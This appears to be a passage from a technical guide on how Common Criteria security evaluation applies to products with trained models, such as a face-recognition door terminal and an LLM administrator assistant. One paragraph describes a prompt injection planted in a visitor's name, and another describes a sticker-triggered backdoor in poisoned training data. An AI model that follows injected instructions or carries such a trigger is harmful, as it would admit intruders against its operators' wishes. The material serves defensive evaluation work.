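| T.MASK: an attacker shows a photograph or mask of an employee | OE.FACE, OE.GUARD |
| T.WEIGHTS: an attacker replaces the weights file | OE.NETWORK |
| A.ENROL: administrators enrol the right people | OE.ADMIN |

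By convention, names beginning with "O." are objectives for the product and names beginning with "OE." are objectives for its environment. Here OE.FACE requires an accurate face function, OE.GUARD requires a receptionist who watches the camera, and OE.NETWORK requires a network without attackers. This ST could pass, because CCMB allows the environment to counter threats and the evaluator judges whether the objectives are sufficient and necessary, not how many of them the product fulfils. But the product is responsible for only one row, the PIN lockout.

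To judge how useful a certificate is, a reader can start by looking in this table for the threat that matters to them. If the threat is missing, the ST contains no claim about it. If only an "OE." objective addresses the threat, the customer is responsible for countering it. If an "O." objective addresses it, the reader can trace that objective to its SFRs and check whether any of them concerns faces.

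A protection profile limits how much a developer can assign to the environment. In one of CCMB's examples, a developer whose ST claims conformance to a firewall profile may not add the assumption that the firewall is connected only to trusted devices, because that would remove the threats the firewall exists to counter. This limit doesn't help when the profile itself assigns a great deal to the environment. The German Federal Office for Information Security's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile* makes the environment responsible for storing face data, protecting against malicious software and controlling the door.

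Patel attributes bad boundaries mainly to marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible and to consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory will accept. Corrections are expensive because test plans and other documents depend on the boundary. In the revision history of a 2015 Canadian ST, the developer recorded that it had expanded the TOE in response to the certifier's objections.

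Patel recommends naming, before signing the contract, the person who will supply design evidence and testing access for each component inside the boundary. For the face network, the terminal maker needs someone who can explain the design and someone who can give the laboratory a way to feed in test images. If nobody can, the maker should move the boundary.

### Absolute claims and error rates

A door terminal that uses a face-recognition network cannot meet the natural claim that "only enrolled persons are admitted". The network converts each face to a list of numbers, and the terminal accepts any face whose list is similar enough to a stored one. Some strangers will match an employee this way, and the evaluator needs to find only one of them to fail the claim. Even if testing finds no such stranger, the evaluator cannot conclude that none exists.

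The alternative is to claim an error rate. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly reports as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A claim needs a limit for both rates because, as the Federal Office for Information Security points out, a developer can bring the false match rate close to zero by accepting more false non-matches.

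The claim also has to state what counts as one try. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's, but the door terminal compares it with everyone on its list. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 per comparison and the office has 200 enrolled employees. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one employee would be

$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{200} \approx 0.02$

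or about one in fifty. To keep the chance at 1 in 10,000 per try, the terminal would need a false match rate of about 1 in 2 million per comparison. An ST that gives the rate per comparison and doesn't mention the number of employees could therefore make the terminal look about 200 times better than it is.

The conditions for a claimed error rate matter as much as the rate. They include the lighting, the distance, the camera, the version of the weights and the similarity threshold in the comparison code. They also include the population, because a network that makes few errors on average may make many more for one age group or skin tone. If the developer omits a condition, neither the evaluator nor the customer knows when the claim applies.

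Error rates of this kind apply to strangers who show their own faces, and they are a poor way to claim resistance to masks because an attacker does not choose a mask at random. If the terminal rejects 99 out of 100 masks, attackers will look for the one it accepts and tell others how to make it. The Federal Office for Information Security considers error metrics for this purpose unsuitable for its kind of certification. Under its profile, the developer instead names the types of fake that the product must detect. The profile deliberately excludes attackers who invent new types, and its assurance package contains no vulnerability analysis. A developer who wants the certificate to cover such attackers would have to add one.

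### An extended requirement for the face function

Part 2 of the standard has components for authentication, but none has a place to state an error rate, so the developer may define an extended component, which the evaluator examines under ASE_ECD. The developer has to show where the component belongs among the existing classes and families, follow their format, and list the requirements it depends on. An extended component is allowed only if existing components cannot clearly express the same thing, though CCMB does not expect the evaluator to try every combination of them.

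The component must also be measurable and objective. "The terminal shall recognise faces with adequate accuracy" would fail, because two evaluators could disagree about what is adequate. A requirement for the door terminal could read as follows:

> **FIA_FID_EXT.1 Face identification with limited error rates**
>
> **FIA_FID_EXT.1.1** The TSF shall identify enrolled users by face with a false acceptance rate not exceeding [assignment: value] per attempt and a false rejection rate not exceeding [assignment: value] per attempt, each for the upper bound of a [assignment: percentage] confidence interval.
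>
> **FIA_FID_EXT.1.2** The TSF shall meet both rates with up to [assignment: number] enrolled users and under [assignment: measurable operating conditions].
>
> **FIA_FID_EXT.1.3** If the TSF detects that [assignment: one or more of these conditions] do not hold, the TSF shall [assignment: action] instead of identifying the user by face.
>
> Dependencies: FMT_MTD.1 Management of TSF data

The terminal maker might fill in 1 in 10,000 for false acceptance, 5% for false rejection, 95% for the confidence interval and 200 users. The conditions could be light between 100 and 1,000 lux at the face and a distance of 40 to 80 centimetres. The ST would define an attempt as one undisguised person standing in front of the camera for up to three seconds.

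The confidence interval prevents a developer from claiming a low error rate from a small test. The limit applies to the upper end of the interval, so a hundred attempts without an error would not support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

The third element moves part of the burden from the environment to the product. The terminal measures the light and asks for the PIN when it is too dark, so the developer does not have to assume that the customer keeps the entrance well lit. The evaluator can read the code that performs this check. The dependency on FMT_MTD.1 is included because anyone who can change the similarity limit can change both error rates.

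Published biometric requirements have a similar form. In a January 2026 draft from BIO-iTC, the technical community that writes Common Criteria requirements for biometrics, the developer may choose a false match limit of at most 0.01% and a false non-match limit of at most 5%. That draft covers people unlocking their own computers, and the German profile excludes systems that search a list of people. A door terminal that searches such a list would need its own component. Neither document's requirements depend on how the developer built the matching function. The German profile describes the TOE as a capture device, any additional sensors and the "necessary software", which would include a trained network.

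The problem is harder for other kinds of model. Patel thinks it is still unclear what an SFR for a classifier should state. Biometrics has standard definitions of its errors, and a laboratory can measure them by recruiting test subjects. But malware authors change their programs in response to a network that detects them, so an error rate measured on last year's samples may not describe next year's.

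CCMB also expects an extended functional requirement to be testable and traceable through the descriptions of the product. The sample requirement is testable, and an evaluator can trace it to the camera interface and the module that contains the network, but no single line of code or weight contains the figure of 1 in 10,000.

Developers under the United States scheme may not write such a component themselves, because the scheme's profiles allow no additions. They have to wait until one is added to the profile, perhaps with material from the ISO project on AI functions.

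### Protecting the model or testing its behaviour

An ST can also treat the model as something to protect, like a stored password. On 1 October 2026, speakers at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) argued for this approach and for evaluating the model's own behaviour.

*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) presents a modular protection profile from CLR Labs, a French testing company, intended for any kind of machine-learning system. CLR Labs takes its list of AI-specific assets from prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard that supports the EU's AI Act. Evaluators then focus conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing on these assets. CLR Labs contrasts this with the usual approach, in which evaluators try to exploit the model itself, and considers its own method a solid basis for certification.

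For the door terminal, the assets might include the weights, the stored face data and the similarity threshold. An evaluator would check whether an attacker could install a modified weights file through the update function, copy the face data from the memory chip, or lower the threshold through the administrator's port. Laboratories know how to do these checks, which matter because an attacker who can replace the weights doesn't need to fool the model with a mask.

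Seira Hidano of KDDI Research in Japan takes the opposing view in the ICCC talk *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). Hidano is an editor of ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard for rating how much effort an attack on a deep-learning model takes. Hidano argues that traditional security measures are often insufficient because AI systems face threats of their own, such as adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. For example, someone might wear glasses with a printed pattern that causes the face network to mistake them for an employee. The door would open even though the weights file was intact and every access control worked.

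The two views are closer than they seem, and much depends on which assets the ST lists. The German biometric profile names the decision as the primary asset. If an ST for the door terminal did the same, wearing the patterned glasses would be an attack on an asset, and an evaluator doing conventional penetration testing would have to try them. If the ST lists only files and settings, the evaluator can finish without showing the camera a face. The certificate would then be useful evidence that nobody can tamper with the terminal, but buyers could easily mistake it for evidence that the terminal recognises people correctly.

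The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is working on a broader method. According to ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), a group of laboratories and other organisations that ANSSI convened in 2025 has developed approaches based on the Common Criteria, with some extensions. These approaches are not tied to a particular use or assurance level, and the group wants international approval for them.

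### Products built on language models

The range of possible requests to a large language model, and of its answers, is so wide that an error rate under stated conditions is hard to define. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep such a model out of the TSF. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), a talk by Seth Nielson of the security company Crimson Vista, proposes a way to do this at EAL2 under the existing standard. The model would be an isolated component outside the TSF, with predictable "mediator" components between it and everything that matters for security. The developer would then meet the requirements for security architecture and vulnerability analysis through the mediators.

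Suppose the maker of the door terminal adds an assistant for administrators. An administrator types "let Dana in until Friday", and a language model translates the request into a command such as `grant(user=114, until=2026-12-11)`. A guard in ordinary code accepts only commands from a short list, checks that an administrator has logged in, rejects any period longer than 30 days, and shows the administrator the exact command to confirm before it runs.

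The ST could claim that nobody gains access unless a logged-in administrator confirms it. A visitor might register under a name that contains instructions to the model, hoping the assistant will follow them when it reads the visitor list. Even if the model then produced a command to admit the visitor, the guard would not run it without confirmation. By reading the guard's code, an evaluator can establish that the claim holds for every possible output of the model.

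The guard cannot check whether the command matches the administrator's request. If the administrator asks to remove Daniel and the model produces a valid command to remove Dana, the guard has no grounds to reject it. The administrator may notice the mistake on the confirmation screen, provided that ordinary code generates the screen's text from the command. If the model wrote the text, the screen could name Daniel while the command removed Dana.

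Other claims concern the meaning of the text, for example that the assistant never reveals who was in the building last night. A guard could block the log file or search the answers for names, but the model might disclose the same information in a paraphrase. Giving the model no access to the log would be safer. If the assistant needs the log, the developer might use a second model to judge the answers. The claim would then depend on the second model, which would belong in the TSF.

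Randomness is probably not the main obstacle to evaluation, although Nielson's argument starts from the premise that under the Common Criteria the same input should produce the same output, which language models do not guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security, also counts deterministic control of probabilistic outputs among the main security concerns. However, laboratories routinely evaluate random number generators, whose output nobody should be able to predict. The face network can return the same result every time it receives the same image, and the evaluator still cannot tell from the weights what it will do with the next one.

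The restriction to EAL2 may not be essential either. At EAL4, a developer could in principle supply the guard's code and leave out the language model's weights, as with the terminal that needs both a face and a PIN. The evaluator would examine the separation between the guard and the model more closely and try to break it with stronger attacks. For claims that a guard cannot support, Nielson proposes a longer-term change to the standard, in which protection profiles would include functional packages that define guardrails for probabilistic outputs. Whoever writes these packages would still have to decide how an evaluator can measure whether a free-text answer breaks a rule.

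## Submitting a model as design and implementation evidence

If a face alone opens the door, the face network belongs to the TSF, and a maker who claims EAL4 must put it through the same ADV work units as the PIN lockout. Suppose the ST uses the extended requirement FIA_FID_EXT.1 to limit false acceptances to 1 in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator then has to trace that limit from the ST through the interfaces and the design to a line of code, as they did with the lockout's limit of five.

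The table compares the two functions. "Form only" means that the developer can supply a document that fits the wording of the work unit, but the document tells the evaluator little about whether the claim is true. CCMB's examples of an implementation representation do not include a trained model, so the results for the face function are inferences from the text, and a certification body could decide otherwise.

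| Work units | Evidence for the PIN lockout | Evidence for the face function | Result for the face function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV_FSP.4-5 and 4-6, parameters | four digits | a colour image of a stated size | pass |
| ADV_FSP.4-7, actions | opens for the right PIN unless blocked | opens for an enrolled face, within stated error rates | form only: the text does not settle which faces open the door |
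| ADV_FSP.4-8 and 4-9, error messages | "PIN blocked" | "too dark", "not recognised", "photograph suspected" | pass |
| ADV_FSP.4-10 to 4-12, links to the SFRs | keypad and administrator's port | camera | pass |
| ADV_TDS.3-2 and 3-9, modules and their purpose | how the module compares and counts | the architecture, and what the developer trained the network to do | form only |
| ADV_TDS.3-10, module interfaces | PIN in, result out | image in, 512 numbers and a score out | form only: nobody can describe the numbers one by one |
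| ADV_TDS.3-16, accuracy against the SFRs | blocks after the fifth wrong try | nothing that corresponds to 1 in 10,000 | fail |
| ADV_ARC.1-4, tampering | protected memory for the count | a signed weights file and size checks on images | pass |
| ADV_ARC.1-5, bypass | every call to `open_door` | the same calls, but no view inside the network | pass for the code, form only for the network |
| ADV_IMP.1-1, level of detail | source file | weights, architecture and code | pass if the weights are included |
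| ADV_IMP.1-2, form | source file | weights or training pipeline | depends on the interpretation |
| ADV_IMP.1-3, match with the design | `>= 5` matches "after the fifth" | layer sizes match, but behaviour cannot be compared | fail |

Since a single fail decides the overall verdict, the terminal does not reach EAL4 if the evaluator applies the work units this strictly.

### What the design documents can describe

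The developer can still document a good deal. For the door terminal, the functional specification and the design could contain the following:

- Input: a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, taken when someone stands in front of the camera.
- Pre-processing: the terminal cuts out the middle of the image, shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels and scales each brightness value to between 0 and 1. If a second network finds the face in the image, that network needs its own description.
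- Architecture: the type, size and order of the layers, and the 25 million weights with their version number.
- Output: 512 numbers that describe the face, and a fake score between 0 and 1.
- Limits: the values of the similarity limit and of the limit on the fake score, and the test from which the developer derived both.
- Operating conditions: the light, distance and number of enrolled users given in the ST.

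The code that acts on the output is as easy to trace as the PIN lockout:

```
face, fake_score = network(image)
if fake_score > FAKE_LIMIT:
    refuse()
elif best_similarity(face, enrolled) >= MATCH_LIMIT:
    open_door()
else:
    ask_for_pin()
```

The evaluator can confirm that the terminal checks for fakes before it opens the door, and that only an administrator can change the two limits. The evaluator can also find errors in pre-processing. For instance, the developer may have trained the network on images that store each pixel as red, green and blue, while the terminal's camera delivers blue, green and red. The terminal would still work, but with more errors. An evaluator could find this mistake by comparing the design with the camera code, without understanding the network's weights.

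CCMB rejects the description "parameter i which is an integer" because a description must explain what the parameter means. Describing the camera image as "an array of 921,600 integers" would be just as poor. The developer must also explain the meaning of every error message. The developer should explain "Photograph suspected" as meaning that the fake score exceeded its limit, because the terminal will sometimes show this message to a real employee.

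### Where the description stops

From EAL4 up, a module description has to be detailed enough for someone to write the module from it. CCMB gives the example of TCP, whose public standard is very detailed but is not an adequate design description because it isn't specific to one implementation. The developer has to add the actual interfaces and a description of the algorithm.

Two programmers working from the description of the PIN module would write programs that accept and refuse the same entries. But two teams working from the description of the face network would choose their own images and train their own weights, so their networks would disagree about some faces even though both could fit the description. CCMB requires the new module to have identical interfaces but only to be "functionally equivalent to the description of the purpose", and the purpose here is to tell people apart.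 The face network arguably meets that wording, but its description does not determine which strangers the terminal admits.

The gap is between the 37,632 numbers that enter the network and the 513 that leave it. The developer can state that the network turns images of one person into similar lists of numbers, but that is what the developer trained it to do, and it may not do so for every person. The module's interface has the same problem. CCMB expects the developer to identify and describe each field of a data structure, but nobody can say what the 37th of the 512 numbers stands for. An evaluator could treat the whole list as one field, which satisfies CCMB's wording.

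ADV_TDS.3-16 is harder to satisfy. The evaluator has to understand the mechanism and assess whether it meets the SFR. If there is too little detail to tell, CCMB has the evaluator consider whether the developer left out a module or described one too briefly. With ordinary software, readable source code can make up for a thin design, and CCMB tells evaluators not to demand a full algorithm when the code is self-evident. For the face network, more detail would not help, because neither the design nor a full printout of the weights would show the evaluator how often a stranger gets in.

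The security architecture description is less affected. The developer can explain how the terminal checks the signature on the weights file at start-up and prevents an oversized image from overwriting memory. To rule out bypass, the developer argues that no interface gives access without invoking the security function. An intruder in patterned glasses doesn't bypass the face check in this sense, because the terminal still runs the check but gets a wrong answer.

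A hidden trigger is harder to classify. Suppose someone secretly added images of many different people wearing the same sticker to the training data, all labelled as one person, and the network learned to rely on the sticker. If an employee had the sticker on their coat at enrolment, the system would then match every later visitor wearing one to that employee. An evaluator who searched the code for `open_door` would find only the ordinary call. CCMB notes that checking for the absence of functionality is harder than checking for its presence, and a text search doesn't help with either inside a network.

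### The weights as the implementation representation

The result of the ADV_IMP units depends on which files count as the implementation representation. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines this as the "least abstract" form of the TSF, which needs no further "design refinement". In the 2025 errata, CCMB explains that "design refinement" means detailing the design. A terminal maker could apply the definition to the weights, the training pipeline, or only the inference code, which runs the network on an image.

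If the developer submits the weights with the architecture and the inference code, the evaluator receives a weights file of about 100 megabytes, at four bytes per weight. The file fits the definition well because the factory copies it into the terminal with no further design decisions.

It is less clear whether the weights are also in the form that development personnel use. Engineers do not edit weights by hand, but they load, test and convert them. For example, they might round each weight to a single byte so that the network runs faster on a small chip. The evaluator should then receive both versions, since CCMB wants every form of the implementation representation that the developer uses. Comparing the two would be worthwhile because rounding can change which faces match.

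With these files, the evaluator can confirm that the weights are the ones in the product and that the layer sizes match the design. They can also run the network on any image without a terminal and record what each neuron computes, which helps with tests and attacks. But the evaluator cannot take a few thousand weights and judge whether they implement the behavior in the module description, which is the kind of comparison ADV_IMP.1-3 requires.

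### The training pipeline as source code

To make a face network behave differently, engineers change the images, labels, training code or settings and then train again. The training pipeline is therefore, in the most natural sense, the form that development personnel use, and the weights resemble a compiled program. The words "least abstract" do not rule this out, because the Common Criteria names source code as an example even though a compiled program is less abstract.

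The comparison with a compiler is weakest for design decisions. A compiler chooses the order of instructions and where to keep each value, but it must preserve the meaning of the source code. The programming language's definition determines what `wrong_tries >= 5` does, but no comparable definition determines what a million labelled images imply for a stranger's face.

The text allows two interpretations of "design decision". It can mean only a decision made by a person, in which case the training run contains none, or anything that settles how the product meets a requirement, in which case the training run contains almost all of them. Even under the first interpretation, which is more lenient, the developer has to record what people decide along the way. For example, developers often train several networks and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Without a record of that choice, an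 evaluator who followed the pipeline would end up with several candidates and still have to choose one.

The evaluator could read the training data and pipeline. They might find photographs mislabelled as real faces, or discover that the data contains no silicone masks although the ST claims protection against them. They could also compare the pipeline with a design document that describes the training, and the two might match. A match would show how the developer made the network, which is weaker evidence than knowing how the network treats a face. The pipeline counts as source code only if it produces the weights in the product, and reproducing those weights exactly can be difficult.

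### The weights as configuration data

A developer might argue instead that the inference code is a general calculating program and the weights are its settings. The evaluator would then receive a few hundred lines of architecture and inference code, perhaps with a mathematical library, and could read and sample this code like any other program, so all three ADV_IMP work units would pass.

Treating the inference code alone as the implementation representation is the most convenient interpretation for the developer and the hardest to reconcile with the Common Criteria. The TSF includes all hardware, software and firmware on which the product relies to enforce its SFRs. The terminal certainly relies on its weights file, although whether that file is software is open to dispute. Generating the TSF from the inference code would still require determining 25 million weights, so it is difficult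 to maintain that the code leaves no further design decisions.

For comparison, the developer of the PIN lockout could move the limit of 5 tries out of the program and into a settings file, as `max_tries = 5`. The evaluator would then check the number in that file.

Calling the weights configuration data also makes other work units relevant. CCMB lists configuration files among the interfaces an evaluator should look for, and counts individual values in the Windows Registry, where Windows stores its settings, as parameters. The developer has to describe every parameter meaningfully from EAL2 upward, two levels before source code is required. In the module design at EAL4, a module's parameters also include the global data it reads, so the weights could count as parameters even if the developer argues that no user can reach the weights file and it therefore isn't part of an interface. On a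 strict interpretation, a developer who avoids submitting the weights as code would have to describe 25 million of them as parameters.

The evaluator could conclude from the inference code that the terminal performs the arithmetic correctly and rejects a damaged weights file. These findings are useful, but they would also hold for a network that admits everybody.

The most useful submission would contain the weights, the training pipeline and the inference code, because CCMB's stated goal is to give the evaluator whatever information best supports the analysis. However, a certification body might accept this package and treat the statement "this weights file implements the module called face network" as the mapping between design and implementation. The terminal could then receive an EAL4 certificate even though nobody had compared the learned behaviour with the design. In its introduction,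 the Common Criteria cautions that unsuitable evaluation methods can produce "meaningless evaluation results" and advises certification bodies to check for this.

### The comparison with very large programs

A critic could object that evaluators don't read large programs in full either. Reading ten million lines of code at five seconds per line would take about 19 months without a break, roughly twice as long as reading the weights at one per second. CCMB considers a full reading impractical. The critic might ask why a network should have to meet a higher standard if laboratories can certify an operating system after reading a small part of its code.

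The usual reply is that an evaluator can answer a specific question about a large program by reading a small part of it. To find out what can open the door, the evaluator searches for `open_door` and gets a list of the places where it appears. They may have to read a few hundred lines to follow the path from the keypad to the lock, but most of the program's millions of other lines don't affect the answer. If a line is unclear, they can ask the programmer who wrote it.

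None of these methods works for the weights. A 1% sample would contain 250,000 numbers, and the evaluator could not learn from them how the terminal treats masks. The weights contain no words to search for, and no engineer can explain a particular weight. Nearly every weight is used in the calculation for every image, so the evaluator cannot isolate a small group that handles masks and ignore the rest.

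The reply holds only if the program is reasonably well organised. Code in which any part can change any other is also hard to understand one part at a time, so it differs from a network only in degree. Common Criteria requires good internal structure only from EAL5 upward.

A network can be easier to evaluate than ordinary code in some respects. The inference code performs the same fixed sequence of multiplications and additions for every image. By reading it, the evaluator can establish that, whatever the weights are, the network returns exactly 513 numbers and cannot open a file, contact a server or write to the PIN counter. The evaluator can rarely be as certain about ten million lines of ordinary code. This evidence supports claims that the network cannot interfere with other functions, but not the claim that it recognises people correctly.

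### Levels within reach

EAL1 to EAL3 remain possible in principle for a terminal whose TSF includes the network, because those levels do not require the developer to supply an implementation representation. At EAL1, the evaluator only judges whether the interface descriptions seem plausible. Even at EAL3, where the design is described only down to subsystems, CCMB expects an account of the key data and of how the parts control one another, but not an algorithm. A description of the stored face data, the two limits and the order of the checks would probably be enough.

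At EAL2 and EAL3, the evaluator must still determine that the design accurately meets each SFR, so the problem with the 1 in 10,000 error rate remains. However, CCMB cautions evaluators at these levels that the subsystem descriptions are not meant to provide "perfect" assurance. An evaluator could reasonably accept a description of the mechanism and rely on the tests to check the error rate.

A product containing a trained model can reach EAL4 only if the certification body accepts a weaker match between design and implementation than the wording of the criteria suggests. ISO lists AI-specific application notes for such work units as part of ISO/IEC 26160, which is still under development.

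At EAL5, the developer must also show that the whole TSF is well structured, which has no agreed meaning for a network. CCMB defines a module in procedural software as one or more source files that cannot be divided into smaller compilable units. Layers are the obvious equivalent in a network, but training does not give each layer its own purpose, and each depends on the outputs of earlier layers. The developer could propose other criteria, such as the use of a common architecture, and the certification body might well accept them as an industry convention. However, they would not make the network easier to understand, which is the stated purpose of the requirement.

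Whether a network meets the complexity limit at EAL6 may depend on what counts as a decision point. The inference code has very few, so by that measure the network is simpler than the code around the PIN lockout. If each neuron whose output can be either zero or positive counts as one, the total could run into the millions. CCMB also regards unused or redundant code as an obstacle to understanding, and developers can often delete a large share of a network's weights with little effect on its results.

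The formal model, also required from EAL6, has the opposite weakness, because the developer can write one that looks complete. The rules could state that the door opens if the PIN is correct or if the network reports a match. From these rules, the developer can prove that the door never opens for any other reason. But the developer must also formalise the claim about error rates, which for a stranger without a PIN could read:

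$P(\text{door opens} \mid \text{stranger}) = P(\text{match} \mid \text{stranger}) \le 0.0001$

The equality follows from the rules, but the inequality is an assumption about the weights. CCMB permits unproven assertions in a formal proof if the developer explains them and they do not make the theory inconsistent. This assumption does not make the theory inconsistent, but the proof would then assume what the buyer wants to know. Proving the inequality would require mathematical analysis of the weights.

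The 2022 edition allows a multi-assurance evaluation, in which different parts of the TSF have their own sets of assurance requirements and one further set applies to the entire product. The terminal could meet EAL2 as a whole, with the source code requirement and the other EAL4 components added for the PIN lockout only. Someone would first have to write a matching combination of protection profiles, since the standard does not allow a developer to split the levels in the ST alone. Buyers could see from the ST that the laboratory had examined the PIN function's source code but had evaluated the face function without examining its source code.

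## Functions already certified without reading their behaviour from source

Common Criteria laboratories already evaluate some functions whose behaviour nobody can read from source code. The circuit diagram of a chip that turns electrical noise into random numbers doesn't show which bit comes next. Many phones unlock when they recognise a face or fingerprint, and the part that compares faces is often a trained network like the one in the door terminal. For both functions, evaluators accept measurements instead of tracing a claim to code, but only under conditions that other kinds of model may not meet.

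### Evidence about a noise source

The door terminal needs random numbers for the keys that encrypt its connection to the building's server. An attacker who could predict the numbers could compute the keys. A typical generator combines a noise source, which produces unpredictable raw bits, with an algorithm that expands a short random seed into as many numbers as the product needs. The algorithm is ordinary code, so a laboratory can test it by comparing its outputs for given inputs with the correct answers, but this test does not work for the noise source because there is no correct output to compare against.

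In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has rules for both parts, AIS 20 for deterministic algorithms and AIS 31 for physical noise sources. They have applied in the German Common Criteria scheme since 1999 and 2001, according to Schindler's *New AIS 20/31 with a focus on cryptographic postprocessing*. Version 3.0 of their shared mathematical reference appeared in September 2024. Developers can already use it, but in late 2025 BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* still listed the matching evaluation methodology as unfinished. The American counterpart for noise sources is SP 800-90B, which the standards institute NIST published in January 2018, according to Hall's *SP 800-90B Entropy Source Validation Workshop* (2021). NIST wrote it for its own validation programme for cryptographic products, but Patel notes that the United States scheme's protection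 profiles require a similar assessment.

Both sets of rules measure unpredictability as min-entropy. If a source produces the value $j$ with probability $p_j$, its min-entropy is

$H_\infty = -\log_2 \left( \max_j p_j \right)$

An attacker's best single guess is the most likely value, so min-entropy describes the worst case. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1. According to Schindler, a developer can claim a lower bound between 0.98 and $1 - 2^{-32}$ per output bit in the strictest German class, PTG.3. At 0.98, an attacker would guess a bit correctly at most 50.7% of the time. For the seed of a deterministic generator, the German rules require at least 240 bits of min-entropy in total.

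*Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by NIST and BSI staff, reports that in Germany the developer gives the laboratory prototypes, a description of the generator and evidence that the generator meets the requirements of its class. For a physical noise source, this evidence includes a stochastic model, a set of probability distributions that should contain the true distribution of the raw bits.

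Suppose a chip in the door terminal amplifies the noise voltage across a resistor and outputs 1 if the voltage is above a reference level and 0 if it is below. Physics predicts that the voltage follows a normal distribution with some standard deviation $\sigma$. In a real chip the reference level is never exactly in the middle. If the manufacturer can guarantee that it is off by at most 5% of $\sigma$, the more common bit has a probability of at most

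$\Phi(0.05) \approx 0.52$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The min-entropy is then at least $-\log_2 0.52 \approx 0.94$ per raw bit, provided the chip waits long enough between samples for them to be independent. To improve this, the chip can take the raw bits in pairs and output 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The more common output now has a probability of at most $0.52^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.5008$, which gives a min-entropy of about 0.998. The chip still has to meet the other requirements of its class, but an evaluator can follow every step from the circuit to the figure in the claim.

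The evaluator also needs raw output, taken before any such processing. NIST requires at least 1,000,000 successive samples, plus 1,000 samples after each of 1,000 restarts, according to Sönmez Turan's *SP 800-90 Series Update*. The restart data can reveal a source that looks random in one long run but begins the same way after every restart. The developer collects the data for every operating environment in the claim. The laboratory then runs a standard assessment tool on the data and writes a report for the validation authority to review.

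With a million bits, an evaluator can measure the share of ones to within about 0.1 percentage points. If the chip produced 53% ones, the evaluator would know that the stochastic model or the manufacturer's guarantee was wrong. Without the model, the data are much weaker evidence, and Barker and colleagues accept black-box statistics only as a "sanity check" on an entropy estimate. For example, if a chip encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and output the results, it would pass the statistical tests, but anyone who knew the key could predict every bit.

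A million samples may be too few even for checking the model. UL, a testing company, objected in its *SP800-90B final comments* (2019) that repeated assessments of the same source give a spread of estimates, so a single estimate gives the tester little information. UL asked its own customers for at least 100 million samples.

### Health tests and missing evidence

A noise source that works in the laboratory can fail later through ageing, heat or a manufacturing defect, so both sets of rules require health tests inside the product. Under AIS 31, a start-up test checks for severe defects before the generator releases any numbers, a total failure test stops the output if the noise disappears, and an online test monitors the quality of the raw bits during operation. BSI doesn't prescribe particular tests, but the developer has to show that the chosen tests are effective and that the online test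 fits the stochastic model.

NIST defines two continuous tests, though developers may substitute their own. One raises an alarm if the same value repeats too many times, and the other if a value becomes too common. In the door terminal's chip, the chance that the next 22 raw bits all repeat the last one is below one in a million, so a run of that length justifies an alarm. The final version of SP 800-90B requires 1,024 consecutive samples for health tests, down from 4,096 in the second draft, according to NIST's *SP 800-90B changes 2nd draft to final summary*.

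Developers often struggle to supply this evidence. Patel describes products whose noise source is inside another company's chip, where the vendor can't document the source and the chip supplier refuses to. Ordinary firmware may have no way to export the raw bits, and a small device may not have enough storage for them. Evaluators have worked around this with scripts that compress the data and move them off the device in pieces. To see a health test fail, the evaluator often needs a special build from the vendor, which differs slightly from the product customers buy. A terminal maker that buys its face network could have the same problems.

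The German rules also cover random number generators that no physical theory describes. The ICMC conference talk *Non-Physical Random Number Generators According to AIS 20/31* (2026) names the Linux generator /dev/random as an example of software that collects unpredictability without a dedicated noise circuit. Barker and colleagues explain that such a generator needs no stochastic model and can rely on a heuristic estimate of its entropy. BSI puts it in a separate class, NTG.1, and doesn't allow it to seed a generator in DRG.4, the strictest class for single deterministic generators. A buyer can therefore tell from the class in the ST what kind of evidence the developer supplied.

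### Error rates for faces and fingerprints

The general framework for biometrics is ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard that adapts the Common Criteria and its methodology to biometric products. It covers recognition errors and the detection of fakes separately. BIO-iTC sets the detailed rules for phones. Its *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (January 2026 draft) applies the limits of 0.01% for false matches and 5% for false non-matches to the upper end of a confidence interval, with a confidence level of at least 80%.

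Under BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022, replaced by a new edition in February 2025), the developer measures these rates and writes a performance report, on which the evaluator relies "solely". The evaluator confirms that the test was objective and repeatable and that the reported rates are within the claim. BIO-iTC justifies this by assuming that people use the function only to unlock a device, not for payments or other sensitive services, and that the device limits failed attempts. The door terminal controls access to a building and so far has no limit on failed attempts, so its maker could not use the same justification.

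The developer must break down the participants by age group, gender and ethnic background, and report how it recruited them. The report also covers the location, temperature, posture and time between enrolment and test. Operators may discard bad images only under written criteria, and must report how many they excluded. If the developer modified the phone to export data, the report must explain why this did not affect the results.

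In BIO-iTC's worked example, a phone allows five fingerprint attempts. To support a false acceptance rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 30,000 impostor trials with no errors. The developer can get them from 174 people by comparing each person's prints with everyone else's, since $174 \cdot 173 = 30{,}102$. The developer can support a false rejection rate of 5% with 80% confidence if at most five of the 174 people fail to unlock their own phone.

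This calculation counts comparing Ann's sample with Ben's template and comparing Ben's sample with Ann's template as two trials. BIO-iTC does not allow this if the algorithm treats both directions alike. The door terminal's similarity calculation probably does treat them alike, so its developer would need 246 people for the same number of trials. Either way, the trials are not independent, because each person appears in hundreds of them. This weakens the statistical evidence, but BIO-iTC accepts it.

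None of the performance report's six headings covers the images the developer used to train the matcher. BIO-iTC allows developers to recruit their own employees as test subjects, and those employees may also have supplied training images. The matcher could perform better on their faces than on customers' faces, and the report might not show the difference.

### Tests with fake faces and fingerprints

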